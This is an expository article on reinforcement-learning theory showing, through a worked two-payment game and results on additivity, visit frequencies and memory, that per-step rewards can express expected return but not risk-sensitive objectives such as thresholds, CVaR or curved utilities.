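# Why per-step rewards cannot express objectives over the distribution of total reward, and what this means for reward design

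## Expected return and the return distribution

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts it shifts towards behaviour that collects more reward. Developers have used it to train board-game programs, robot controllers and chatbots.

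Most tasks involve chance, so the same behaviour can produce a different total reward each time, and a designer has to decide what makes one distribution of totals better than another. The standard approach is to have the agent maximise the expected sum of its rewards. This suits many purposes, but people often care about something else, such as reaching a target with high probability or avoiding very bad totals. Mirzanejad, Bourdache and Mouaddib (2026), in *Long-Term Sequential Decision Making Under Risk*, compare two plans for a small two-stage problem. The cautious plan ends with a total of 20 with probability 0.99 and −110 otherwise. The aggressive plan ends with 40 with probability 0.9 and −100 otherwise. The aggressive plan has the higher average, 26 compared with 18.7, but is ten times as likely to end in a large loss. Someone who prefers the cautious plan might hope to make the agent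 choose it by designing the rewards differently. Whether that can work in general is a precise mathematical question that requires some definitions to state.

### States, policies and returns

The usual model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state and reward given the current state and action. "Markov" means that once the current state and action are known, nothing earlier affects those probabilities. So a *per-step reward* is a number that depends only on the current state, the action, and the outcome of that step.

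The *return*, written G, is the sum of the rewards in one episode, that is, one run of the task from start to finish:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later counts for about a third as much. In tasks that are sure to end, γ can be 1, and then G is the plain sum of the rewards.

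A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. A *memoryless* policy uses only the current state and possibly the time step. (The usual term is "Markov", or "stationary" if the policy also ignores the time step.) A history-dependent policy may use anything from the episode so far, including the rewards. Every history-dependent policy has a memoryless counterpart with the same expected return, so memory does not help when policies are judged by their average return. This fails for other ways of scoring returns, and *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that some history-dependent policies then do better than every memoryless one.

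For a fixed policy and starting state, the *return distribution* gives the probability of each possible value of G. The expected return E[G] is a single number, the mean of this distribution.

### The two-payment game

A game with two payments and no discounting shows all of this. Payment 1 is 0 or 2, each with probability ½, and the agent cannot influence it. The agent then reaches the same state whichever amount it received and picks one of two actions. *Safe* pays 1 for sure. *Risky* pays 3 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The return is the sum of the two payments.

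The agent might choose differently after a 0 than after a 2, so there are four possible plans. Each column headed by a number gives the probability of that return.

| Plan | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | – | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | – | 2.0 |
| Always risky | 0.3 | – | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Safe after 2, risky after 0 | 0.3 | – | – | 0.7 | – | 2.1 |
| Risky after 2, safe after 0 | – | 0.5 | 0.3 | – | 0.2 | 2.1 |

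Under the policy "safe after 2, risky after 0", Payment 1 is 2 half the time, and the safe action then adds 1, for a return of 3. The other half of the time, Payment 1 is 0 and the agent takes the risky action, which gives 3 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6. Overall, the return is 3 with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

The two plans with mean 2.1 need memory. The state after Payment 1 carries no trace of what the payment was, so a memoryless policy can only play safe, play risky, or toss a coin (possibly a biased one) between them. This is less artificial than it looks. A delivery robot whose state consists of its position and its battery level, with no record of what it has delivered today, is in the same situation. (Writing the first payment into the state is a real remedy, with costs of its own.)

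### Why the average is easy to work with

The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, however the terms depend on one another. This is what lets an agent plan for the expected return one step at a time. Let Qₜ(s, a) be the best expected sum of rewards still to come if the agent takes action a in state s at time t. For tasks of fixed length without discounting, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, write the optimal Bellman equation, in slightly different notation, as

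Qₜ(s, a) = E[R | s, a] + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · max_a′ Qₜ₊₁(s′, a′),

with Q equal to zero after the last step. In words: the value of an action is its average immediate reward plus the average value of wherever it leads, on the assumption that the agent acts well from there on. One solves it backwards from the end. Replace the maximum with the action that some given policy takes, and the same recursion computes that policy's expected return.

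The two-payment game can be solved by working backward from the last choice. The safe option is worth 1 on average and the risky option is worth 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so the agent maximizes its expected return by taking the risk. The first payment is worth 1 on average, so the whole game is worth 1 + 1.2 = 2.2. The first payment doesn't affect the second choice, because it adds the same amount to both options.

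The whole return distribution also obeys a recursion. The return from a state and action is the immediate reward plus the return from the next state, so its distribution comes from shifting the next state's return distribution by each possible reward and averaging over the possible outcomes. For "always risky", the later return is 0 with probability 0.6 and 3 with probability 0.4, and shifting it by 0 or 2 with equal probability gives the second row of the table. This recursion computes the distribution for a *given* policy, but finding the best policy for some objective on the distribution is a separate problem.

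There is another way to write the expected return, which matters more for what follows. The *visit frequencies* of a policy say how often, in expectation, it takes each action in each state at each time step. Call them dₜ(s, a), and let r(s, a) be the average reward for that state and action. Then

E[G] = Σₜ Σ_s,a γᵗ · dₜ(s, a) · r(s, a).

The rewards are fixed coefficients, so the policy affects the expected return only through its visit frequencies. Many papers sum these frequencies over time steps, weighted by the discount, and call the result an occupancy measure. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman, 2022) states this dependence as a lemma and also proves that for any policy, however much of the past it uses, a memoryless policy exists with the same frequencies. The proof needs a mild finiteness condition, which holds whenever γ is below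 1.

Policies with matching frequencies can still produce different episodes. In the game, "safe after 2, risky after 0", "risky after 2, safe after 0" and a memoryless policy that tosses a fair coin all take each action half the time. All three have a mean return of 1 + ½ × 1 + ½ × 1.2 = 2.1, but their chances of a return of at least 3 are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.45, respectively. Laroche and colleagues give a simpler example with one state and two actions, "loop" and "stop". A policy that loops exactly n times and then stops always produces episodes of the same length. The memoryless policy with matching frequencies stops with a fixed probability at each step, so its episodes vary in length from one action upwards.

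### Ways of scoring a return distribution

*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses *risk measure* broadly, to mean any map from random quantities to numbers. A risk measure is *law-invariant* if the number depends only on the distribution. Here are the four plans' scores under six law-invariant risk measures. Higher is better except for variance, which a cautious designer would want low.

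| Plan | P(G ≥ 3) | E[√G] | Median | CVaR at ½ | Variance | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 0.5 | 1.366 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Always risky | 0.4 | 1.218 | 2 | 0.8 | 3.16 | 0 |
| Safe after 2, risky after 0 | 0.7 | 1.212 | 3 | 1.2 | 1.89 | 0 |
| Risky after 2, safe after 0 | 0.2 | 1.371 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.29 | 1 |

"Always risky" has the best mean and comes first in none of these columns.

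**Expected utility.** This objective uses a single function f to score every policy by E[f(G)]. The square root is a textbook choice for modeling risk aversion because each extra unit of return adds less than the one before. Under it, "risky after 2, safe after 0" narrowly scores best. After a return of 2, the gamble gives 0.4√5 + 0.6√2 ≈ 1.743, slightly more than the safe option's √3 ≈ 1.732. After a return of 0, the gamble is clearly worse than the safe option.

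*Exponential utility* uses f(G) = −exp(−λG) with λ > 0, where a larger λ means more caution. It is also called constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), because willingness to take a gamble does not depend on the amount already won. This property makes it an exception to much of what follows.

A *threshold objective* is also an expected utility, though it is rarely called one. If f(G) is 1 when G ≥ c and 0 otherwise, then E[f(G)] is the probability that G reaches the level c. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) lists other expected utilities, including the expected distance and the expected squared distance from a fixed target, which suit an agent whose return should be close to the target without overshooting it.

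The function f must be applied to the total reward. Mirzanejad and colleagues point out that applying it to each reward separately keeps planning easy but changes what the objective means. In the game, the square root of the second payment alone is 1 for safe and about 0.69 on average for risky, whatever came before. An agent trained on the square roots of single payments would therefore play safe every time, which does not maximise E[√G].

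**Quantiles.** The quantile at level τ is the smallest number g for which P(G ≤ g) is at least τ. The median is the quantile at τ = ½. People in finance call the quantile value-at-risk and usually apply it to losses, which reverses the sign and the level. For example, *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (Shapiro and Li, 2026) defines value-at-risk at level α as the (1 − α)-quantile of a quantity to be minimized. When there are few possible outcomes, the quantile can be ambiguous. *Quasi-convexity in mixtures for generalized rank-dependent functions* (Wang and Wu, 2022) distinguishes the left quantile, defined as above, from the right quantile, which requires P(G ≤ g) to be strictly greater than τ. "Always safe" has a left median of 1 and a right median of 3. The table uses the left median.

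**Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR).** CVaR at level τ is the average return over the worst fraction τ of outcomes. For "safe after 2, risky after 0" at τ = ½, the worst half consists of the zeros, with probability 0.3, and enough of the threes to fill up the other 0.2. The average is (0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 3) / 0.5 = 1.2. A common shorthand, "the average of everything below the quantile", is correct for continuous distributions only. Here it would give 0. For discrete ones Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, give the formula

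CVaR_τ(G) = max over ν of { ν − (1/τ) · E[(ν − G)₊] },

where (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Setting ν = 3 gives 3 − 2 × 0.9 = 1.2 again. At τ = 1 CVaR is the mean, and as τ shrinks to 0 it approaches the *worst case*, the lowest return that has any probability at all. It also goes by average value-at-risk, expected shortfall and superquantile.

CVaR and quantiles can both describe the bad end of the distribution, but they respond differently to rare, extreme losses. Suppose "always safe" came with a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending at −1,000,000. The median would still be 1, but the mean would drop to about −999 and CVaR at ½ to about −1,999. Shapiro and Li treat this as a lack of statistical robustness in CVaR, because a tiny contamination of the distribution can move it by any amount. They add that some authors consider this sensitivity an advantage, because a risk measure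 should reflect large losses. For a designer worried about catastrophes, the second view seems right.

The **variance** of the return is E[(G − E[G])²], its average squared distance from the policy's mean. Returns above the mean increase it as much as returns equally far below. "Risky after 2, safe after 0" has a larger variance than "safe after 2, risky after 0" because its return is sometimes 5. Yet its return is never less than 1, while the other plan has a 30% chance of returning 0.

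All of these measures, including CVaR despite the "conditional" in its name, are *static*, meaning that they are applied once, from the start, to the total return. A *nested* measure scores what remains at every step and feeds that score into the step before. Suppose we apply CVaR at ½ in this way to "safe after 2, risky after 0". After a first payment of 0, the worst half of the gamble is all zeros, so the score is 0. After a first payment of 2, the total is certain to be 3. The first step therefore scores a gamble of 0 or 3 with equal probability, whose worst half is 0, so the nested score is 0, while the static score is 1.2. A single draw paying 3 with probability 0.7 has the same return distribution but a nested score of 1.2. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) identifies it as a main problem with nested measures that their value can depend on when the rewards arrive. Nested measures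 do restore step-by-step planning, but they express a different preference.

### Linear in the return distribution, or not

These objectives fall into two groups, and the division is easy to get wrong, because the word "nonlinear" gets used for both.

Suppose the agent chooses a policy at random before the episode, following policy A with probability λ and policy B otherwise. The resulting return distribution is a weighted average, or mixture, of the two policies' return distributions, with weights λ and 1 − λ. An objective is *linear in the return distribution* if the score of every such mixture is the same weighted average of the two policies' scores.

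Every expected utility E[f(G)] is linear in the return distribution. It equals the sum over all returns g of P(G = g) · f(g), which multiplies each probability by a number that does not depend on the policy. This holds whether f is straight, curved or a step, so a threshold objective is linear in the return distribution even though it is highly nonlinear in the return.

CVaR, quantiles, variance and the worst case all fail, and it takes only Payment 1 to see it. Compare a sure 0, a sure 2, and a fair coin between them:

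| Score | Sure 0 | Sure 2 | Coin between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(G ≥ 2) | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| E[√G] | 0 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Variance | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Median | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| CVaR at ½ | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Worst case | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Only in the top two rows is the last entry the average of the other two. Variance comes out above the average, since, as Wang and Wu remark, throwing a die to decide between two models adds variability. CVaR comes out below it. The formula with ν shows why. For any fixed ν, the expression in braces is an expected utility, and CVaR picks the best ν separately for each distribution. (Shapiro and Li, working with losses, have a minimum where returns have a maximum.)

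Objectives that are not expected utilities often closely resemble ones that are. The expected squared distance of the return from 2 is an expected utility, but variance is not, because it uses the distance from the policy's own mean, which changes with the policy. Similarly, the probability that the return reaches a fixed level is an expected utility, but a quantile, the level that the return falls below with a given probability, is not.

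A score that is nonlinear in the return distribution can sometimes be replaced by a linear one without changing how it ranks policies. One example is the *entropic risk measure*, which *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Vital and colleagues, 2026) uses for costs. For returns, it becomes −(1/λ) · log E[exp(−λG)]. The logarithm makes it nonlinear in the distribution, but it always ranks policies in the same order as expected exponential utility, so the two are the same objective for choosing a policy.

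No relabelling of this kind works for quantiles or CVaR. If an expected utility ranks A above B, mixing the same third option into both in the same proportion cannot change that ranking. This is von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. *Managing Portfolios Across the Return Distribution* (2025) gives a construction that violates the axiom for any quantile. For the median, suppose X pays 1 for sure, and Y pays 0 with probability 0.6 and 2 otherwise. X has the higher median, 1 against 0. If each is replaced by a payoff of 3 with probability 0.375, the median of the X mixture is still 1, but the median of the Y mixture is 2, so the ranking reverses.

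In the two-payment game, CVaR at ½ ranks "safe after 2, risky after 0" above "always safe", 1.2 to 1. If both plans are given a 20% chance of a total return of 0, the scores become 0.36 and 0.6, and "always safe" ranks higher. This violates the independence axiom, because the same change to both plans reverses their ranking. Variance violates the axiom too. A sure return of 0 and a sure return of 2 both have zero variance, but mixing a sure 2 into both gives only the first a positive variance, which breaks the tie.

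### Objectives that look similar

E[f(G)], the expected value of a function of the return, differs from f(E[G]), a function of the mean return. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) calls the first form "inner", because f is inside the expectation, and the second "outer". With a single reward and a strictly increasing f, f(E[G]) ranks policies exactly as the mean does. If f is instead a step function at 2.1, the outer form accepts three of the four plans equally because their means are all at least 2.1, while the inner form gives the chance that the actual return is at least 2.1, which ranges from 0.2 to 0.7 across those three plans. An outer function can, however, express "make this happen at least half the time, and beyond that I don't care". An expected utility cannot, because any utility that favours the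 event favours a higher probability of it.

The gap widens when rewards have several components. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, describe a task with two objectives. The first step gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random, and the agent then chooses one of the same two rewards. The goal is fairness, so f is the smaller of the two totals. If the agent chooses by a fair coin flip, its average total is (4, 4), and f of that average is 4, the highest possible value. But in half the episodes one objective gets 8 and the other gets 0, so the average of f is 2. An agent that remembers the first reward can choose the other one and score 4 every time. Vamplew and Foale advise applying f to the average total when a policy will run many times and only the balance across runs matters, and averaging f over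 episodes when each episode has to turn out well.

Santos and colleagues study a related class of problems, general-utility MDPs, in which the score may be any function of visit frequencies. For example, a robot might have to spread its time over three rooms as evenly as possible (the score is the entropy of the frequencies), or an agent might have to match the frequencies of a demonstrator. If the function is linear, the objective is ordinary expected return. If it is nonlinear, per-step rewards may well be inadequate, but for a different reason, and the function still cannot capture the return distribution. The two plans with mean 2.1 have identical frequencies, so any such function gives them the same score, even though one has a 0.7 chance of reaching 3 and the other a 0.2 chance. Santos and colleagues therefore account for risk separately, by scoring the frequencies produced in each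 individual episode.

Subramani and colleagues prove that two stationary, memoryless policies have the same visit frequencies exactly when they generate the same distribution over whole trajectories. This does not contradict the point above, because neither of the two plans with mean 2.1 is such a policy.

Rewards for sequences of events also go beyond per-step rewards, but they don't concern the spread of the total. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) uses a mining task in which the agent must find equipment, dig up ore and bring it to market. Arriving at the market earns 1 with gold and 1.1 with platinum, but only if the agent completed the stages in that order, so the reward for the last step depends on earlier ones. A *reward machine* handles this with a small automaton that keeps track of which stages are complete. Once the automaton's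 position is part of the state, the reward is per-step again and standard algorithms apply. These algorithms still maximise the average total reward, so the agent remains indifferent to risk. To serve a threshold objective, the added memory would have to hold the running total of the rewards.

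## Why a sum of per-step rewards can express only the mean

Economists usually model caution by averaging a function of the payoff, such as its square root, instead of the payoff itself. For example, a cautious person may prefer a sure 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, even though the gamble has the higher average payoff, 5.5. The average square root accounts for this preference because it is 2.24 for the sure payoff and only 1.66 for the gamble. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, Skalse and Abate (2024) use this choice to ask whether a designer can transform a reward function in the same way.

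In a task with one step, the designer can set the reward to √5 instead of 5, and an agent that maximises its expected reward then takes the safe option. With two steps this no longer works, because the square root has to apply to the total and the designer can only set the reward for each step. Three separate arguments, from additivity, from visit frequencies and from memory, show that no choice of per-step rewards solves the problem, though they rest on different premises and exclude slightly different sets of objectives.

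### Additivity forces a straight line

Suppose an episode consists of two payments, x and then y, and the designer wants new rewards that add up to f(x + y). Let g(x) be the new reward for the first step and h(y) the new reward for the second. The functions g and h can be as strange as the designer likes and need not resemble each other. But h cannot depend on x, because a per-step reward depends only on its own step. So the designer needs

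f(x + y) = g(x) + h(y) for all x and y.

Mathematicians call this Pexider's equation. Netuka (2009), in *Pexider’s functional equation*, solves it with nothing beyond school algebra until the last step:

1. Setting y = 0 gives g(x) = f(x) − h(0), and setting x = 0 gives h(y) = f(y) − g(0).
2. Putting both back into the equation gives f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) − k, where k = g(0) + h(0).
3. Now let F(x) = f(x) − k. Then F(x + y) = F(x) + F(y).
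4. It follows that F(2x) = 2F(x), that F(x/2) = F(x)/2, and in general that F(r) = F(1) · r for every fraction r. If F is continuous, the same holds for every real number.

So f is a straight line, f(x) = ax + k. Maximising its average means maximising the mean return if a is positive and minimising it if a is negative. If a is zero, every policy gives the same average.

The last step doesn't require F to be continuous. Netuka shows that it is enough for F to have an upper or lower bound on some interval, which every increasing function has, including one that jumps at a threshold. Other solutions exist (Georg Hamel found them in 1905), but nobody would want one as a utility, because its graph passes arbitrarily close to every point of the plane.

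The reason for the result is easier to see if one subtracts the equation for one value of the second payment from the equation for another:

f(x + y) − f(x + y′) = h(y) − h(y′).

The right-hand side does not contain x, so an increase in the second payment must be worth the same however much the agent already has. This does not hold for an agent that needs a total of 3, because raising the second payment from 0 to 1 helps only if the first payment was 2, not if it was 0. Nor does it hold for an agent that values the square root of its total, for which raising the second payment from 0 to 3 is worth 1.73 after a first payment of 0 and only 0.82 after a first payment of 2.

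The argument depends on the equation holding for all x and y. In the two-payment game, the first payment is 0 or 2 and the second is 0, 1 or 3, so the equation has to hold in only six cases. Any f that takes the values 0, p, q, p + q and p + 2q at returns of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5 satisfies it, and f is a straight line only when q = 2p. Some nonlinear functions therefore satisfy the equation, but the square root and the threshold at 3 do not.

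### From exact sums to the order of episodes

This derivation asks the new rewards to hit f(G) exactly. Skalse and Abate ask only that they put episodes in the same order as the old ones. Take a set of states, a set of actions and a discount factor γ. Let G₁(ξ) and G₂(ξ) be the returns that two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, give to an infinite sequence ξ of state-action pairs. Their Theorem 2 then reads as follows. If γ ≥ 0.5, and if for all sequences ξ₁ and ξ₂

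G₁(ξ₁) ≤ G₁(ξ₂) exactly when G₂(ξ₁) ≤ G₂(ξ₂),

then there are numbers a and b, with b > 0, such that G₁(ξ) = b · G₂(ξ) + a for every ξ.

In other words, a designer who rewrites the rewards and keeps the order of all sequences has done no more than rescale and shift the returns (an "affine" transformation). The usual utilities for risk aversion all bend, so the theorem excludes them. Skalse and Abate list four corollaries. Each holds for γ ≥ 0.5 and for any R₁ that does not give every policy the same expected return, and each denies that any R₂ has the following return on every sequence:

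| Utility | Return that R₂ would need | Range of α |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | −exp(αG₁) | any α except 0 |
| Power | G₁ to the power 1 − α | α > 0, except 1 |
| Logarithmic | ln G₁ | – |
| Quadratic | G₁ − αG₁² | α > 0, with no return above 1/(2α) |

The cautious exponential utility −exp(−λG) is the case α = −λ, and the square root is the power utility with α = ½. The limit on returns in the last row keeps the quadratic utility from falling as the return grows.

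The proof explains the condition on γ. The discounted count of a state-action pair is the sum of γᵗ over every time t at which the pair occurs in the sequence. The return is a weighted sum of these counts, with the rewards as the weights. The counts always total 1/(1 − γ), so the possible lists of counts lie in a simplex (a triangle, if there are three pairs). Sequences that repeat one pair forever are its corners, and sequences that use only two pairs lie on the edge between two corners. When γ is at least 0.5, these sequences fill the whole edge, because every number from 0 to 1/(1 − γ) is a sum of some of the powers 1, γ, γ² and so on. (At γ = 0.5 this is binary notation.) The lists on which G₁ takes a given value form a flat slice through the simplex, and if the slice passes through the centre, the points where it crosses the edges determine it. G₂ must also be constant on those points,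 and therefore on the whole slice, so the two linear functions can differ only by a scale and a shift.

With γ = 0.4 the edges have gaps: a sum that includes the first power is at least 1, and a sum without it is at most 0.67. Skalse and Abate leave open whether the theorem needs γ ≥ 0.5, but it does need some lower limit. Take γ = 0.1 and a single state with three actions that give rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Discounted to the current step, all later rewards add up to at most 0.22, so the sequence with the larger reward at the first step where two sequences differ has the higher return. Changing the 2 to a 3 raises that 0.22 to 0.33 and leaves the order of all sequences unchanged, but no linear function maps 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 1 and 3. The lower limit matters little in practice because, as Skalse and Abate remark, designers typically set γ to 0.9 or more.

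The table omits threshold objectives. The theorem does not cover them because a step function gives equal values to episodes that G₁ ranks differently, but a shorter argument shows that per-step rewards cannot express them either. Suppose a per-step reward had a return of 1 on every sequence that reaches the level and 0 on every other. Unless all sequences succeed or all fail, repeating some pair forever gives a return of 0 and repeating some other pair forever gives 1. A sequence with the first pair once and the second from then on has a return of γ, which is neither 0 nor 1.

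This argument shows that no per-step rewards *add up* to an expected utility with a curved or stepped f. It doesn't cover CVaR or the variance, because neither assigns a score to a single episode. It also depends on any state-action pair being able to follow any other, and in some environments where that is false, a curved f is possible. A designer might settle for less than Skalse and Abate require, namely rewards that order individual episodes differently but still rank *policies* by E[f(G)].

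### Equal visit frequencies, equal scores

A policy affects its expected return only through its visit frequencies, meaning how often it takes each action in each state. No choice of per-step reward can therefore give different expected returns to two policies with the same visit frequencies.

A tiny task shows what this costs. There is one state and there are two steps. Action a pays 1 and action b pays 0. One policy tosses a fair coin to choose the first action and then repeats it, so it collects 2 or 0. Another tosses a coin and then switches to the other action, so it always collects 1. Both policies take each action half the time at each step. Whatever numbers r₁ and r₂ the designer attaches to the actions at the two steps, both policies have the expected reward

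½r₁(a) + ½r₁(b) + ½r₂(a) + ½r₂(b).

A policy that tosses a fresh coin at each step has it too. The three return distributions are nothing alike:

| Policy | Return | Mean | Variance | P(G ≥ 1) | E[√G] | CVaR at ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, then repeat | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Coin, then switch | always 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coin at each step | 0, 1 or 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.5 |

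Any objective that distinguishes these policies is beyond the reach of per-step rewards, whatever its formula, so CVaR and the variance now fall together with the square root and the threshold. The example also brings back the straight line. Let a pay x and b pay y, for any two amounts. An expected utility that ranks policies as some per-step reward does must tie "repeat" with "switch", which means

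½f(2x) + ½f(2y) = f(x + y) for all x and y.

The value of f halfway between any two points must be the average of its values at those points, so f must be a straight line, given the same mild condition as before. Here we assume only that the reward and the objective rank policies the same way, not that a sum of rewards equals f(G).

Averaging the discounted counts from the proof of Theorem 2 removes the difference between "repeat" and "switch". In this example, which has no discounting, the counts for a and b in a single run are (2, 0) or (0, 2) under "repeat" and always (1, 1) under "switch". The average is (1, 1) for both, and the expected sum of per-step rewards depends only on that average.

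Ties like this are easy to find. RL Theory's *The Fundamental Theorem*, a page of lecture notes, gives a recipe for a memoryless policy that matches the frequencies of a given policy with memory. In each state, the memoryless policy takes each action with a probability equal to that action's share of the original policy's visits to the state. Applied to "repeat" or to "switch", the recipe gives "coin at each step". It works for one starting distribution at a time, so the same memoryless policy may not match the original from every starting state. Laroche and Tachet Des Combes (2023) note that textbooks have reported this equivalence for decades for countable sets of states and actions, and they study it for continuous ones in *On the Occupancy Measure of Non-Markovian Policies in Continuous MDPs*.

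The same difficulty arises, in a slightly different form, among plans that use no memory beyond the time step. This matters because "repeat" and "switch" both use memory, so a designer who trains memoryless agents may have no reason to rank them. Skalse and Abate, and Subramani and colleagues, compare only memoryless policies. Suppose the aim is a return of exactly 1, so that the plans "a then b" and "b then a" succeed, while "a then a" and "b then b" fail. Under any per-step reward, the totals of the two good plans add up to r₁(a) + r₂(b) + r₁(b) + r₂(a), and so do the totals of the two bad plans. Both good plans therefore cannot score above both bad ones.

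*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) states the general condition. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit frequencies. All weighted averages of the good points form one region, and all weighted averages of the bad points form another. A per-step reward can put every good policy at or above a cut-off and every bad one below it if and only if these two regions do not meet. In the example, they meet at the point where the agent takes each action half the time at each step.

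The coin example shows only a problem with ranking plans. A designer who wants high returns loses nothing in it, because "a then a" always collects 2 and a per-step reward can easily make that plan the best one. Showing that a trained agent can end up with the *wrong behaviour* requires a task whose outcomes depend partly on chance.

### A threshold that requires memory

In the two-payment game, suppose the designer wants a return of at least 3. After a first payment of 2, the safe action brings the total to 3 and always succeeds, while the risky action succeeds with probability 0.4. After a first payment of 0, the safe action brings the total to 1 and always fails, while the risky action still succeeds with probability 0.4. The agent should therefore play safe after a 2 and take the risk after a 0. Averaged over the two first payments, this plan succeeds with probability 0.7, compared with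 0.5 for always playing safe and 0.4 for always taking the risk.

Suppose the designer can choose any per-step rewards. Let u(x) be the new reward after a first payment of x, S the average new reward of the safe action, and K that of the risky action. Since the agent is in the same state after either payment, S and K do not depend on x. After a first payment of x, the agent compares u(x) + S with u(x) + K, and u(x) cancels. The action with the higher average new reward is therefore better after both payments. If S and K are equal, all four plans tie, including "risky after 2, safe after 0", which succeeds only 20% of the time.

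So a reward that gives the agent a definite preference can at best make it always play safe, which succeeds with probability 0.5 when 0.7 was achievable. No memoryless policy can exceed 0.5, since one that plays safe with probability p succeeds with probability 0.5p + 0.4(1 − p).

Giving the agent a memory, such as with a recurrent neural network, does not help much if the rewards stay the same. The agent *could* then carry out the plan that succeeds 70% of the time, but no per-step reward ranks that plan above both constant plans, because its expected reward is exactly halfway between theirs. Training that works as intended will therefore not teach the agent to use its memory this way.

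Like the coin example, this argument applies to any objective for which the right action depends on the rewards so far. The threshold, the square root and CVaR at ½ are all such objectives. In this game, the square root favours "risky after 2, safe after 0" and CVaR favours the reverse. As Skalse and Abate put it informally, whether a gamble is worthwhile can depend on how much reward the agent has already received.

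Under exponential utility, the better next action does not depend on the rewards already received. A first payment of x multiplies exp(−λG) by the same factor, exp(−λx), whichever action follows. Marthe and colleagues prove that for tasks of fixed length without discounting, the mean and the exponential utilities are the only objectives that backward recursion can optimise exactly. Even so, no sum of per-step rewards can express exponential utility. With λ = 1, exponential utility is −0.57 for "coin, then repeat" and −0.37 for "coin, then switch", but every per-step reward scores the two equally. So an objective can have an optimal policy that ignores past rewards and still be impossible to write as a per-step reward that ranks all policies correctly.

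### More flexible rewards and larger penalties

These results hold even if the reward varies with time. The additivity argument used different functions g and h, and the coin example used different rewards r₁ and r₂. Marthe and colleagues also let both rewards and policies depend on the time step. Time dependence does help in some cases. For example, rewarding a at the first step and b at the second makes "a then b" the single best plan, and so produces a return of exactly 1. But a time-dependent reward still cannot distinguish "repeat" from "switch", and it does not help in the two-payment game, where the agent makes only one choice, always at the same time.

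Another idea is to let the reward *depend on the outcome of the step*, so that the designer pays for what happened and not just for what the agent did. Suppose the new reward is 1 whenever the second payment is 3, and 0 otherwise. Then risky is worth 0.4 on average and safe is worth nothing, so the agent always takes the risk. If the reward is 1 whenever the second payment is at least 1, safe is worth 1 and risky 0.4, and the agent always plays safe. Neither version produces the plan that switches, since an outcome-dependent reward enters the agent's calculation only through its average. He and Cevher (2023), in *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, give the general substitution: a reward r(s, a, s′) that depends on the next state s′ can give way to

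r(s, a) = Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · r(s, a, s′),

and every policy keeps its expected return. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, allow rewards of exactly this kind, which may depend on the state, the action and the next state but not on the history. They study three ways of defining a task and find, for each of them, tasks that no such reward captures.

Another option is a *larger penalty* for losing, which most designers would probably try first if the agent gambles when it shouldn't. Suppose the agent keeps its original payments but loses M whenever the risky action pays nothing. The risky action is then worth 1.2 − 0.6M on average, and the safe action is worth 1.

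| Penalty M | Value of risky | What the agent does | P(G ≥ 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | always risky | 0.4 |
| ⅓ | 1 | indifferent | anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.6 | always safe | 0.5 |
| 100 | −58.8 | always safe | 0.5 |

Here G is the original return, without the penalty. As M grows, the agent switches from one constant plan to the other without settling on the plan the designer wants. At M = ⅓ it might follow that plan, but the reward doesn't favor it over even the worst of the four. Adding another penalty for a first payment of 0 doesn't help, because all plans incur it equally often. Changing the discount factor scales the safe and risky options equally, so it doesn't affect the choice between them.

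The designer could solve this by giving a bonus of 1 at the end of every episode in which the two payments add up to at least 3, and no other reward. The average bonus is exactly the probability that the designer cares about. But whether a second payment of 1 earns the bonus depends on the first payment, so the bonus is a per-step reward only if the state records what the agent has collected so far.

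## What it means for a reward to express an objective

In the two-payment game, no per-step reward makes "safe after 2, risky after 0" the single best plan, but a reward of 1 for the safe action and 0 for the risky one does make "always safe" the single best. Whether rewards can express an aim therefore depends on what the designer requires of them. A designer may want one chosen policy to be optimal, a set of acceptable policies to score higher than all the others, or every policy to be ranked correctly. In each case, the designer may also want the same reward to work in every environment.

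### Making one policy optimal

Every deterministic memoryless policy is optimal under some reward. One such reward is 1 whenever the agent does what the policy would do in that state, and 0 otherwise. The policy then receives 1 at every step, and any policy that acts differently in a state it visits receives less. Skalse and Abate set aside this meaning of "express", under which a reward only has to make the desired policy optimal, because it makes the question trivial.

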